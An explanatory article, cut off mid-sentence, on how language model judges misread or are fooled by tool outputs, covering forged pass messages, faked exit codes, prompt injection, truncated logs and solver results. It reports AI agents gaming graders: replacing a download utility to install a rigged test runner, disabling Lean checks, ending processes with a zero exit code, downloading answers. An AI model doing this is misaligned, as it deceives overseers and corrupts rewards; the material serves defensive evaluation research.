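# Language model judges misreading or being misled by tool outputs

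## How a language model judge uses tools

A language model judge, which many engineers call a grader, is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that evaluates another system's work. The work may be an essay, a piece of code, or the record of an AI agent moving a database from one server to another. The judge reads the work and instructions about what counts as good, then returns a pass or a fail, a number, or a choice between two candidates. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training, so a mistake the judge makes consistently can end up in the next model.

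*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the simplest version of a language model judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C is any accompanying material (a rubric, a reference answer, part of a log), and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can draw on what it learned in training, but it cannot gather more information.

Reading the text alone is often not enough to judge it, and You et al. give two reasons. Sometimes the deciding fact is outside the text. If an agent reports that it saved a file, for example, the judge has to open the folder to check. At other times the judge lacks the knowledge to assess what it reads, as when a medical answer quotes a dosage and the judge does not know the current prescribing information. Developers therefore give judges tools, such as a code interpreter, web search, a mathematical solver or a database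 connection. Code execution and search are the most common in the survey's sample of 34 tool-using judges.

The evidence that tools improve verdicts is mixed. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges web search and code execution and measured how often they picked the better of two answers. On long factual answers, tools raised a GPT-4o judge's agreement with the correct labels from 63% to 81% when it had a bare prompt. With a more elaborate prompt, the same model started at 78% and tools raised it only to 80%, so the better prompt alone produced most of the improvement that tools did. Across all their tests, the tools helped in many cases but not in others. On three standard benchmarks, You and colleagues also found no uniform advantage for judges that carry out their own checks, though those benchmarks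 consist of fixed pairs of answers and only partly test the ability to find evidence.

### From question to verdict

For example, a language model judge might grade a program using a tool that runs ten hidden tests, which the program's author has never seen. The program passes eight and fails two, so the correct verdict is a fail, but its code also contains a line that prints "10 passed".

The judge first chooses a check. In the system that Findeis and colleagues built, a language model answers a few questions about the submitted text, such as whether running code might help to assess it. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge without tools. Other judges follow a fixed rule, call a tool only when the evidence seems weak, or use each result to choose the next check. If the judge chooses a check that doesn't address the right question, even an accurate result won't help.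 In the example, the choice is easy because the hidden tests exist to check the submission.

The harness, the software around the judge that starts programs and collects their results, then runs the check. It launches a test runner, which loads the submission and calls its functions with the test inputs. The runner counts eight passes and two failures. But running the tests also runs the submission's code, including the line that prints "10 passed".

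A language model cannot observe a running process directly, so the harness gives it the result as text. The harness collects what the programs printed and may add the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it finishes (by convention, zero means success). It then pastes the text into the judge's prompt, possibly after cutting the middle out of a long log.

The code that passes tool calls and results to a judge is easy to get wrong. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, examined a pipeline whose rendering code copied an agent's messages but left out the separate field that held its tool calls. Of the 60 steps the judge had to assess, 53 arrived blank. Every file still matched its recorded checksum, because a checksum shows only that the file hasn't changed since the checksum was recorded. Findeis and colleagues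 drop information on purpose. Their code tool can write new tests, run them over several rounds and draw a conclusion, but the final judge receives only the last conclusion.

The judge then reads its prompt, which in the example contains two counts, "10 passed" from the submission and "8 passed, 2 failed" from the runner. The text of the counts doesn't show who wrote each one, so the judge has to work out where each came from and what it covers.

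Last, the judge decides on a verdict. The same model reads the evidence and makes the decision, but it can understand the evidence and still return the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that examined the evidence, stated the correct conclusion in their own words, and then returned the opposite verdict because a note in the prompt claimed that an expert had already found otherwise.

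### Reading a log and running a check

Some judges do only the last two of these steps. Xu (2026), in *Don't Read the Log*, studied judges of AI-generated video that receive frames from the clip and an execution trace, which records the agent's calls, their arguments, and the results and statuses returned. Such a judge neither chooses nor runs any checks, and it cannot investigate an entry that looks odd. Xu points out that a status of "success" on a video-generation call means only that the call returned, so the entry would be the same whether a woman in the clip drinks from her mug or merely holds it.

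The judges in the experiments by Brown and colleagues receive the agent's record too, but they can also run code, query the database and inspect the files that the agent left behind. If the agent claims to have migrated 200 rows, the judge can open the new database and count them.

You et al. call this second kind an agent-as-a-judge, and define it as an evaluator that builds its verdict "through explicit checking operations and the use of their results". At least one operation must obtain evidence, verify a specific point, or reassess a judgment in light of another check's findings. They describe the process as a loop. At each turn t, the judge is in a state sₜ, which holds the work under evaluation and everything found so far. It takes an action aₜ, such as running a test, and receives an observation oₜ. An update rule u then gives the next state, sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). When the loop ends,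 the judge derives its verdict from the final state.

The definition is wider than the name suggests, because it includes systems in which the model doesn't choose what to run, such as one that always runs the same test suite and gives the judge the results. It excludes a system in which five copies of a judge each give an overall score and then vote, since none of them checks anything specific.

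*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an intermediate case. Its judge starts without the agent's record but has read-only tools for looking through it, including the screens shown to the agent, its reasoning, and the code it ran. The judge must make a plan before it can use the evidence tools. It has more control over where it looks than a judge that reads a finished log, but it cannot learn anything that the record left out.

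A judge that can use tools to check things itself has an advantage over one that relies on the log it is given. However, each tool call returns more text that the judge must interpret.

### The oracle machine

Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems take, has an idealised model of a machine that consults something outside itself. The model goes back to Turing's *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), which describes a machine that follows its ordinary rules until it reaches a special internal state. An oracle then determines whether a certain coded mathematical statement is true, and the machine moves to one of two states depending on the answer. Turing said only that the oracle's nature is such that it "cannot be a machine".

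A lecture handout from the University of Amsterdam's *Computational Complexity* course gives the modern form of the oracle machine. The oracle is a set O of binary strings that stays fixed throughout the run. The machine writes a string on a special tape and enters a query state. One step later, however hard the question, it is in the "yes" state if the string belongs to O and in the "no" state if it does not, and the tape is unchanged. The answer is correct by definition, because O is the set of strings for which the answer is yes.

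Let O be the set of all programs that pass the ten hidden tests. A judge with an oracle for O could grade the submission with one query. It would write the program on the oracle tape, enter the "no" state because the program is not in O, and fail the submission. The line that prints "10 passed" would never run, and even if it did, the judge would not see the output because the oracle returns only yes or no.

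A real tool, such as a test runner or a solver, can fail in three ways to give the judge the truth.

One problem is that a tool's answer may depend on the program being judged in an unintended way. Some dependence is necessary, since the tool is run to learn about the program, but problems arise when the program also writes part of the report on itself. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) contrasts two ways of checking whether an attack worked. When a program dies with a segmentation fault (a crash caused by accessing memory it isn't allowed to use), the operating system observes the crash. But when a scanner searches a web server's reply for signs of a successful attack, it is reading text written by the server under test.

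The answer also arrives as text, in the same prompt as the rubric, the task and the submission. Tool output here means any text or status that came back from something the judge or harness ran or queried. A developer can mark where the tool output begins and ends, but the markers are text too, and a program that prints text can print something that resembles them. An oracle machine doesn't have this problem, because its "yes" is a state of the machine, which no string on the tape can imitate.

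A learned model must also interpret what a tool returns. After a "yes", an oracle machine looks up its next move in a table. In the survey's loop, the update rule u determines what happens next, and when u is a language model, its reading of "8 passed, 2 failed" depends on its training and on whatever else is in the prompt. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their fact-checking tool relies on the language model to judge what the web search returns, with no further verification. *Hearsay* (2026) tested how well models read the records that agents leave behind. Models from three vendors agreed more on what had gone wrong in a run than on where their evidence for it came from, and all of them overrated the quality of their evidence. This is worrying for the example, where the judge must decide which of two counts to believe.

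### Three failures and two kinds of error

Because a judge has to interpret tool output, it can misread that output even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In a version of the example without the "10 passed" line, the runner correctly reports two failures, but the harness trims the log to its last few lines, which don't include the failures. The judge sees no errors and passes the program.

A judge may accept a forged success message, which is output that looks like a passing result when the check did not pass or did not run. For example, the judge may mistake a "10 passed" line printed by the author's code for the test runner's summary and stop reading there. The author may have meant no harm. Perhaps they wrote ten tests of their own, all of which pass, and forgot to remove the summary. The judge's prompt contains the same characters either way, so the judge cannot use the author's intent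 to decide whether the output is genuine.

A program can also print a sentence telling the judge to record a pass. This is called prompt injection, and a judge that complies has obeyed the program it was supposed to assess. You et al. list this risk among the drawbacks of giving judges access to tools. The injected instruction need not claim anything about the tests, and it can only work on a reader that follows instructions. Fujiyama and Shamim found that injected instructions fooled none of the fixed rules they tested, while very short forged strings fooled most of them. A developer who replaces the model with a simple text search therefore removes the risk of injection but may make forgery easier.

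Any of the three can cause a false accept, where the judge passes work that failed, or a false reject, where it fails work that succeeded. The submission with two failing tests can only produce a false accept. A false reject could occur if a correct program prints an error message for bad input, as its specification requires, and the judge mistakes the message for a crash.

The two errors need to be counted separately because overall accuracy can hide either one. If 95 of 100 submissions are good, a judge that passes everything is 95% accurate even though it falsely accepts every bad submission. Some judges can also decline to answer, as in the pipeline Xia and colleagues examined, and an abstention counts as neither error.

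Whether a false reject or a false accept does more harm depends on how the verdict is used. In the video systems that Xu studied, a false reject sends a good clip back for an expensive, unnecessary second attempt. A false accept ends the repair process with the fault still in the clip, and when the verdict serves as a training reward, it also reinforces the faulty work in the next model.

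## Finding out who can write what the judge reads

The judge in the running example can't tell from the text alone who wrote each of the two counts it receives. The judge's builder can find out before any submission arrives by reading the code that collects the evidence. From that code, the builder can list every channel, or route by which evidence reaches the judge, and note who or what can write to each one.

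*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), which presents BenchJack, an automated auditor for AI agent benchmarks, contains a checklist for finding out who can write what the judge reads. An auditor checks whether the agent and the evaluator share a file system, database or browser. They also check whether the tests run inside a container (an isolated software environment) that the agent controls, and whether the evaluator reads the agent's logs, screenshots or files without validating them.

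### The inventory for the running example

In the example, the test runner and the submission run in the same process. Suppose also that an AI agent wrote the submission and the judge receives a log of the agent's work.

| Channel | Intended writer | What the submission or its author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text | Test runner | Print anything into the same stream |
| Exit code | Test runner | End the shared process with any number |
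| Test report file | Test runner | Change the results before or after the runner saves them |
| Agent log | Software that runs the agent | Supply the agent's messages and tool calls, and influence what the tools return |
| Value read back by the harness | Submission, in reply to an input that the harness chooses | Return any value, but without knowing which value will pass |

Printed text is the easiest channel to write to. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs, takes its verdict from the test log. According to a note in the harness's code, a submission can print lines that look like passing tests, and the harness catches them only if the test command also exits with an error. In the example, two tests fail and the runner exits with an error, so the harness would catch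 the fake lines unless the submission also changed the exit code.

A submission can also fake the exit code, even though the operating system delivers it separately from the printed text. The operating system passes on whatever number the process ended with, and the submission runs inside that process. According to the *Exit codes* page of the documentation for pytest, a common Python test runner, zero means that the runner collected all the tests and they all passed, one means that some failed, and five means that it found no tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes submissions that end the process with a zero before the tests compare any results, so the harness receives the code for a full pass.

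Running the submission in its own process can protect the runner's exit code, but it doesn't help a harness that relies on the exit code of the submitted program itself. Houlamy and colleagues report that the designers of the Rewardkit Worker, a recent tool for isolating submitted code, acknowledge this gap in their design document.

A harness can also weaken a channel by copying its contents into a less secure one. The grading system in *SWE-Factory* (2025) captures the test command's exit code, prints it on a marked line in the log, and then searches the log for that line. This avoids the need for a separate parser for each test framework's log format. However, the submission can also write to the log, so the inventory should list the exit code as printed text.

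A program can parse a test report file more easily than a log, but the format doesn't affect who can write the file. Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild the grading of existing benchmark tasks, and told the agents not to treat a test runner's report as evidence, because the submission's code runs in the runner's process and can rewrite the report. They made an exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work, because there were sometimes thousands of them and converting them by hand would have taken a lot of work. As a result, a submission can still forge the regression results in 87 of the 112 tasks they converted from the DeepSWE benchmark, but not the results for the feature the task asks for.

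The framework, which is the software that runs the agent, saves the agent log, but much of the log's text comes from the agent and the tools it called. *Hearsay* reports an audit of sixteen deployed agent frameworks, none of which kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A cryptographic seal on the log doesn't solve this problem. When the researchers made one framework write and seal 28 false records, the seal verified on all of them.

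In the same study, the models that read agents' records overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that didn't come from the agent's own words. Because the harness has the source of each piece of text, a builder should have it label each passage with its writer instead of leaving the judge to infer who wrote it.

A value read back by the harness differs from the other channels because the submission is supposed to write it. In one DeepSWE task, an agent must add a feature to a small programming language so that an expression returns every second letter of "abcdef". The original test keeps the expected answer, "ace", in the same environment as the submission and reports a pass or a fail. In the version that Houlamy and colleagues built, the environment receives only the expression and returns a value, which a separate program that the submission cannot reach compares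 with "ace". A false report that the test passed has no effect, because the separate program accepts only values. To pass, the submission must return the right value for an expression it first receives during testing, which requires doing the task if the tests are good.

When an agent takes actions instead of returning an answer, the harness can read back the effects. *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a framework that uses the execution trace, logs in which external services record the requests they received, and a snapshot of the environment taken after the agent stops. The agent still wrote the files in the snapshot and the contents of the requests, but these are the work being evaluated, not the agent's account of it.

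### Tracing a channel further back

The inventory also has to cover whatever each writer depends on. Houlamy and colleagues describe an agent that replaced a download utility while working on a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The test setup later used that utility and installed a modified test runner, which reported success whether or not the agent had solved the task. An inventory that listed the test runner as the report's only writer would have left out the agent, which could modify the runner.

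An agent can still influence the checks when they run in a separate environment. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An isolated verifier took the submitted files and rebuilt the project from scratch, as intended. But the files included a setting that turned off part of Lean's own checking, and the verifier gave full marks to an invalid proof. The agent changed what was checked through files it was allowed to submit, without touching the verifier itself.

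Such gaps are common in benchmarks in use. Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents write 429 attacks that tampered with the grading of tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and the original graders accepted 230 of them. The replacement graders accepted none, but this is weak evidence that they are secure, because the researchers included a converted task only if its new grader rejected every attack written for it.

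Zheng and colleagues automate part of the search with taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and traces where it can flow. Their tool checks a task's files and settings, before any agent runs, for paths from anything the agent controls to the score. On three benchmarks it found between 77% and 100% of the chains of weaknesses that human reviewers had confirmed, compared with 23% to 94% for BenchJack.

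An inventory can show that a verdict could have been forged, but finding out whether a particular agent forged it requires evidence from the run. In one task that Zheng and colleagues examined, agents had to work out which records in a dataset referred to the same entity, and the answers were available online. One agent worked from the data it was given, another downloaded the answers, and both received the same score. Using records kept by the evaluation software, Zheng and colleagues classified 96% of runs correctly, compared with 36% for a detector that used only the transcript.

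### The reachability gate

Fujiyama and Shamim turn the inventory into a formal test and apply it to the fixed rules that decide whether a security scanner's attack on a web service worked. They assume the attacker controls the service's reply, including its text, status code and headers. The attacker cannot control values that the tester generates for each run, messages sent directly to the tester's own server, or what the real service has stored and returns when the tester makes a separate request.

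For a decision procedure D, they define two quantities that are each 0 or 1:

- R(D) = 1 if input that the attacker controls reaches the decision.
- K(D) = 1 if the attacker can know the decisive value, meaning the value that would produce a confirmation.

Their product, G(D) = R(D) · K(D), is the reachability gate. If G(D) = 1, the attacker knows what to write and has somewhere to write it, so Fujiyama and Shamim predict that the decision is forgeable. If either quantity is 0, they predict that it is not forgeable.

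They also count what an auditor would have to read. S(D) is the set of fixed values that the decision consults, such as phrases, status codes and thresholds, and |S(D)| is the number of them. The auditable attack surface, AAS(D), equals |S(D)| when G(D) = 1, and 0 otherwise. Five of the rules they audited show how the definitions work:

| What the rule checks | R | K | Constants | AAS | Under attack |
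|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply contains a known database error message | 1 | 1 | 13 | 13 | Forged |
| Whether the reply took longer than a set time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Forged |
| Whether the reply contains a marker generated for this run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Resisted |
| Whether the reply exposes another user's data, planted by the tester | 1 | 0 | 14 | 0 | Resisted |
| Whether a forbidden change appears when the tester reads the record back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Resisted |

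The number of constants doesn't determine whether an attacker can forge a result. Attempts at forgery failed against the rule with fourteen constants but succeeded against the timing rule, which has only one. The number doesn't reliably predict how difficult forgery is either. Among 400 rules from public scanners, those with more constants tended to need longer forgeries, but two smaller samples showed no clear link. One rule that Fujiyama and Shamim tested compares values without consulting any constants, so its attack surface is 0, yet they forged it. They therefore use G for prediction and report the number of constants separately.

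In the running example, a rule that searches the log for "10 passed" has R = 1, because the submission can print to the log, and K = 1, because anyone can guess the phrase. A rule that accepts an exit code of zero also has R = K = 1 if the runner and the submission share a process. If the harness reads back values and compares them with hidden answers, R is still 1, but K is 0 as long as the submission can't compute the answers without doing the task.

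That condition can fail even when the answers stay hidden. In three of the attacks Houlamy and colleagues ran against their own graders, the submission produced the expected results without the required code. In one, the tests expected outcomes such as an error or a blocked call, which the attacker could infer from the task and the grading code. K is also yes-or-no, but some answers are partly guessable. For example, a submission that guesses at random passes a single true-or-false test half the time.

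### Why a language model judge has R = K = 1

Fujiyama and Shamim give every language model judge R = K = 1, with an unbounded set S that nobody can list. They offer little argument for this, but the reasons are fairly clear. R is 1 because the judge's prompt contains text from the system under test, and K is 1 because an attacker needs no secret to write something that looks like success.

A secret wouldn't necessarily change K for a judge. Suppose the harness puts a random code next to each genuine result and tells the judge to ignore any result without the code. A text search for the code would have K = 0, but a language model might not always follow the instruction, so a convincing line without the code might still persuade it.

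An auditor can read the thirteen error messages in the table's first rule and see everything that triggers it. A language model judge has no such list, because its verdict depends on its learned parameters and on everything in the prompt. The auditor therefore can't tell from the judge's code which texts would produce a pass.

G = 1 means that the design doesn't rule out forgery, though forgery may still be hard. Three of the eight judges that Fujiyama and Shamim tested hardly ever accepted evidence forged from a fixed set of texts. But when the researchers searched for forgeries that would work against one of those three, they fooled it in 8 of 12 cases.

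### How well the gate predicts forgery

Fujiyama and Shamim first applied the gate to all fifteen confirmation rules in one security-testing pipeline. Nine rules had G = 1 and six had G = 0. Their 11 attacks on the rules with G = 1 all succeeded, and their 7 attacks on the rules with G = 0 all failed. But they had developed the gate using these same fifteen rules, so a perfect result was to be expected.

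They then took sixteen rules from six other modules, predicted from the source code which ones they could forge, and recorded a cryptographic hash of the predictions before writing any attacks. They predicted that twelve were forgeable and four were not, and all sixteen predictions were correct. If the predictions had been unrelated to the outcomes, the chance of a perfect split would have been about 1 in 1,800.

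That score depends on a change they made after one prediction failed. They allowed the attacker to insert a line break, which lets text meant for one field start a new line, and applied the wider rules to all seven mechanisms in the affected module. Under the original rules, 13 of the 16 predictions were right. The three errors were all false alarms, where the gate marked a rule as forgeable but the attack failed. False alarms are the safer kind of mistake for someone deciding whether to trust a judge. Allowing line breaks is also more realistic for the running example, since a program that prints text can print them.

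The largest test used public templates for Nuclei, a vulnerability scanner. The templates contain 12,203 confirmation rules written by 1,611 contributors. Fujiyama and Shamim left out 1,278 rules, mostly because they gave the attacker nothing to write to, and scored the remaining 10,925 automatically. They predicted that 10,340 were forgeable and forged 10,325 of those. The other 585 were out of the attacker's reach. The gate's accuracy was therefore 99.9%.

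The figure is less impressive than it looks. The 585 rules count as correct predictions by definition, because the attacker in this test cannot write to the channels they read. Nearly all the rest were forgeable, so someone who called every rule forgeable would have scored 94.5%. The test is good evidence that rules with G = 1 are forgeable, and it shows how common such rules are. It provides no independent evidence that rules with G = 0 are safe. That claim rests on the ten rules with G = 0 that the researchers attacked, six of which they had used to develop the gate.

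The first two tests also covered only one company's pipeline. In the third, the researchers worked from the templates' written specifications and didn't run the templates against live hosts. Shamim and Fujiyama disclose that Shamim works for the company that makes the pipeline and Fujiyama volunteers there. Other researchers have to request the code. None of the three tests involved attacking a language model judge, so the claim that judges have R = K = 1 follows from the definitions, not from these results.

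The values of R and K also depend on who the attacker is. In the tests, the attacker was a third party who could alter the service's replies but couldn't see the tester's secrets. When Fujiyama and Shamim assumed instead that the scanned host was hostile, they forged a further 569 template rules, which left none they couldn't forge, because the scanner sends its secret values to the host as part of the test. A program under evaluation is in the same position as that host. If the harness passes a secret code to the process that runs both the tests and the submission, the submission may be able to read the code and print it next to a false result, which would make K equal to 1 again.

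## Misreading honest test output, error logs and solver results

A judge can return the wrong verdict even when nobody forges the tool output. Sometimes the harness loses part of the evidence before the judge reads it. At other times the judge has all the evidence but misunderstands an exit code, an error message or a solver's answer. Listing who can write to each channel prevents neither problem, because every line is genuine.

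### Evidence lost before the judge reads it

Build tools and test runners can print thousands of lines, so harnesses often shorten their output. *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out digital tasks, uses a judge to classify why runs failed. Its harness removes all screenshots from the record and cuts other observations to a fixed length, 600 characters by default. Such a cut can remove an important error message because of where it appears in the output.

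A harness can also keep only selected parts of a log. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) describes one that keeps the first 1,000 characters, the last 1,000, and any line that matches one of 70 hand-picked failure patterns. In the running example, the judge would probably still see the "8 passed, 2 failed" summary, because it comes at the end. But the harness would drop an unusually worded error in the middle of a long log.

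In *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software*, Kanchi, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the results of security tests. The build system produced two long, overlapping logs for these tests. They found that sending both in full could badly mislead the judge, so they replaced one with a short structured summary.

The judge can also lack a record of the agent's own actions. In the pipeline that Xia and colleagues examined, most of the 60 steps reached the judge blank. To measure the effect, the researchers restored the missing tool calls, repeated the judgements and compared the results.

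The 60 steps came from 30 runs. From each run, the researchers took one step that the benchmark's labels mark as an error and an earlier one that the labels mark as correct. To test whether knowing what happened later helps a judge spot errors, they had each judge assess every step from a partial record ending at that step and from the full record of the run. Each judge assessed every record twice, and the researchers counted an error flag only if both verdicts were "error".

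They summarised the benefit of later context as G = (F_E − P_E) − (F_C − P_C). F and P are the numbers of flags with full and partial records, and the subscripts E and C stand for error steps and correct steps. Subtracting the change on correct steps matters because later context might simply make the judge more suspicious of everything. For the main judge, which ran on Claude Opus 5, the counts out of 30 were:

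| Steps | Tool calls | Flags, partial record | Flags, full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Missing | 2 | 17 |
| Correct | Missing | 0 | 2 |
| Error | Restored | 20 | 22 |
| Correct | Restored | 2 | 2 |

G was 13 with the calls missing, which made later context look very useful, but only 2 with the calls restored. The judge had abstained on the blank steps in the partial records, and because an abstention counts as no flag, these records looked less informative than they should have. The drop of 11 is 0.37 per run (95% interval 0.17 to 0.53).

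The sensible response to a blank step is to abstain, but the other four judges often didn't. The one running on GPT-5.6 Luna marked 22 of the 27 blank correct steps as errors. Including steps with partial records, it flagged 23 of the 30 correct steps before the repair and 7 afterwards, so most of its false rejects came from the rendering fault. The judges differed in their prompts and settings as well as their models, so the study can't show which model handles missing evidence best.

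Even the repaired records left out the tool names and the identifiers that link each result to the call that produced it. If an agent looks up two customers at once and one result is "account closed", the record doesn't show the judge which customer's account was closed. Xia and colleagues didn't measure how often this caused errors.

Two checking programs had approved all the real records. They were supposed to check that calls and results matched one to one, but both checked only that every call had a result. When the researchers added a result that no call had produced, both programs accepted it. The programs had separate writers, who worked from the same plan and made the same omission. One program also compared a hash of a text with another hash of the same text, a check that can never fail.

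The pipeline could continue after a check failed. In one test, the build step reported an error, but the later steps still ran and a stand-in for the judge read the damaged record. Xia and colleagues added controls that stop the pipeline after any failure, recheck the files just before use, and match every result to a call and every call to a result. Together, these controls stopped 18 of 19 deliberately introduced faults, and the other was in an old script that never ran. However, the researchers knew the code when they designed the faults, and they tested only one pipeline.

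### Runs that look successful

A log without failures can mean that everything passed or that nothing ran. For example, a mistyped folder name can leave the test runner with no tests. Pytest returns exit code 5 in this case, but a harness that only searches the log for the word "failed" will miss the problem. In the running example, the judge should check that ten tests ran and that none failed.

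Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, had to guard against the same mistake in a numerical score. They train models with a program verifier, a tool that tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The verifier breaks the specification into many small claims, called proof obligations, and lists those it couldn't prove. For each category c of obligation, the score is

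r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c,

where N_c is the number of obligations and e_c is the number that failed. If a program doesn't compile, the verifier never reaches the obligations, so e_c = 0 and r_c = 1, a perfect score. Ma and colleagues therefore give such programs a zero.

An exit code can also belong to the wrong program. Suppose the harness shortens the log by running `pytest | tail -n 5`, which sends the test runner's output to `tail` to print only the last five lines. By default, Bash gives a pipeline the exit code of its last command, so if two tests fail but `tail` succeeds, the harness records a zero. Bash's `pipefail` option makes the pipeline return an error if any command in it fails. Without that option, a judge can work out that the zero came from `tail` if it sees the command, but not if it receives only the zero.

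Words such as "success" and "pass" need the same care because they often mean only that a call returned, as with the video-generation status that Xu studied. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asked a simulated tool for statistics over a period whose start date came after its end date. The tool should have returned an error, but it returned data with the status "PASS". The judge compared the two dates and correctly marked the response as wrong.

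Judges sometimes give credit for work that never finished. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on tasks of varying complexity, used a second judge to review suspicious positive scores and reset those that the execution record didn't support. Some of these scores had credited runs that timed out or text that looked like a tool call but hadn't called anything. The review covered only positive scores, so it could not find false rejects.

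### Tests that succeed by failing

An error in a log may be the result a test was written to produce, such as when a program correctly rejects bad input. Developers can also mark a test as an expected failure, in which case pytest reports the failure but doesn't fail the run because of it.

The security tests in the study by Kanchi and colleagues are harder to read because most of them signal success by failing. Each test is meant to show that an application is exposed to a known flaw in a software library it uses. One test passes the library an invalid name that a safe version would reject. The vulnerable version accepts the name, so the test fails with a message that an expected error never occurred, which demonstrates the flaw. Another test also failed with a message about a vulnerable library, but only because its code had compared version numbers, which did not show that anyone could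 exploit the flaw.

An AI coding agent wrote 152 of these tests for 33 Java applications, and a script ran them. GPT-5.1 then read each test's code and logs and judged whether the test demonstrated the flaw. The researchers checked every verdict by hand:

| What the test did | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated the flaw (84 tests) | 69 | 15 |
| Did not demonstrate it (68 tests) | 34 | 34 |

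The judge was right in 103 cases, or 68%, while accepting every test would have been right in 55%. The judge accepted half of the non-working tests it was meant to filter out. It also gave "high" confidence for every verdict, so its confidence was no help in deciding which ones to recheck.

This is the closest published measurement of how well a judge reads honest test logs, but to decide correctly, GPT-5.1 also had to understand what the test's code was trying to do. Kanchi and colleagues think the unusual test structures and project-specific error messages caused many of the mistakes, though they didn't test this explanation. The result is for one model, and newer ones may do better.

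*AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that use tools, has a failure category called "misinterpreted tool output". In its example, an agent was supposed to fix a bug in a computer-vision program but made an unrelated change. The judge lacked the knowledge of the program needed to identify the real bug, and the irrelevant edit distracted it, so better formatting of the tool's output would probably not have helped.

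### What a solver's answer means

Some claims are too broad to test case by case, so a judge may send them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The solver searches for values that satisfy every condition in a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. It returns "sat" if such values exist and "unsat" if none do.

To prove a claim, one asks the solver for a counterexample. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a system that uses solvers to check mathematical certificates written by a language model, writes the claim in the form

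∀z, P(z) ⇒ Q(z),

where z stands for all the variables, P for the premises and Q for the conclusion. It then asks the solver whether

∃z, P(z) ∧ ¬Q(z),

that is, whether there are values for which the premises hold and the conclusion doesn't. The possible answers are:

| Solver's answer | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| unsat | Proved: no counterexample exists |
| sat | Refuted: the solver has found a counterexample |
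| unknown | Undecided |
| timeout | Undecided |
| δ-sat | Undecided: a solution exists for a slightly weakened version of the question |

The last answer comes from dReal, a solver for problems with real numbers.

"Sat" and "unsat" are easy to confuse because "unsatisfiable" sounds like failure but here means success. The meanings also change if the solver receives the claim itself instead of its negation. "Unsat" then means that the claim contradicts the premises, and "sat" means only that the claim is compatible with them. The word "unsat" alone doesn't show which case applies, so the harness should also give the judge the question sent to the solver.

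A timeout shows only that the solver ran out of time. *Quokka* (2025) uses language models to propose loop invariants, facts that stay true each time a program repeats a loop, and a solver to check them. The researchers examined 50 timeouts by hand. In some, the solver couldn't finish even though the proposed invariant was correct and trivial, such as that two variables are equal. A judge that treats a timeout as a refutation would reject these invariants. If it reasons instead that the solver found no counterexample, it may accept a false invariant. LLM2Cert gives the solver 30 seconds, then passes undecided claims to a system that attempts a proof in Lean.

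### Contradictory premises

A solver's proof is only as reliable as its premises. If the premises contradict each other, no values satisfy them, so no counterexample can exist and the solver returns "unsat" for any claim.

Suppose a judge uses a solver to check the claim that a function never returns more than 10. The function takes a whole number x greater than 5 and returns r = x + 1. The claim, r ≤ 10, is false because an input of 10 gives 11. But while translating the problem for the solver, the judge mistakenly adds the condition x < 3. The table shows the solver's answers with and without that condition.

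| Question | With x < 3 | Without x < 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the premises hold while r > 10? | unsat | sat, for example x = 10, r = 11 |
| Can the premises hold while r ≤ 10? | unsat | sat, for example x = 6, r = 7 |
| Can the premises hold at all? | unsat | sat |

The top row is the usual test of the claim. With the mistake, the solver returns "unsat", and the judge would conclude that it had proved r ≤ 10. But testing the opposite claim, r > 10, also returns "unsat", so the judge could "prove" that too. When the tests of a claim and its negation both return "unsat", the premises must be contradictory. The bottom row checks for this directly by sending the solver the premises without any claim.

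Many solvers can also help locate the contradiction. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) asks the solver for an unsat core, a subset of the conditions that can't all be satisfied together. In the example, the core could be x > 5 and x < 3. If a solver doesn't provide cores, one can remove conditions one at a time, keeping each removal only if the rest still can't be satisfied. If the core leaves out the negated claim, the premises conflict by themselves.

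Language models sometimes add premises of their own. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a logic puzzle in which a model assumed that rabbits, squirrels and turtles are separate groups. This is true of real animals, but it contradicted the puzzle's premises, and the model reached a wrong answer. A version of the model trained to work with the solver added the same assumption, but then tested both the conclusion and its negation. It got "unsat" for both, checked the premises alone and reached the correct answer.

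Checking that the premises are consistent doesn't catch a premise that is consistent but unjustified. If the judge had added r ≤ 10 as a premise, the premises would be consistent and the solver would "prove" the claim only because the judge had assumed it. Ma and colleagues therefore compare the specification in the submitted program with the original and search the program for assumptions that the verifier would accept without proof. Some solvers can output a certificate that another program can recheck, but the recheck confirms only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

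### Lean files that compile without a proof

Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter than solvers in one respect: someone has to supply a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. But a Lean file can compile without containing a complete proof. This one-line file does:

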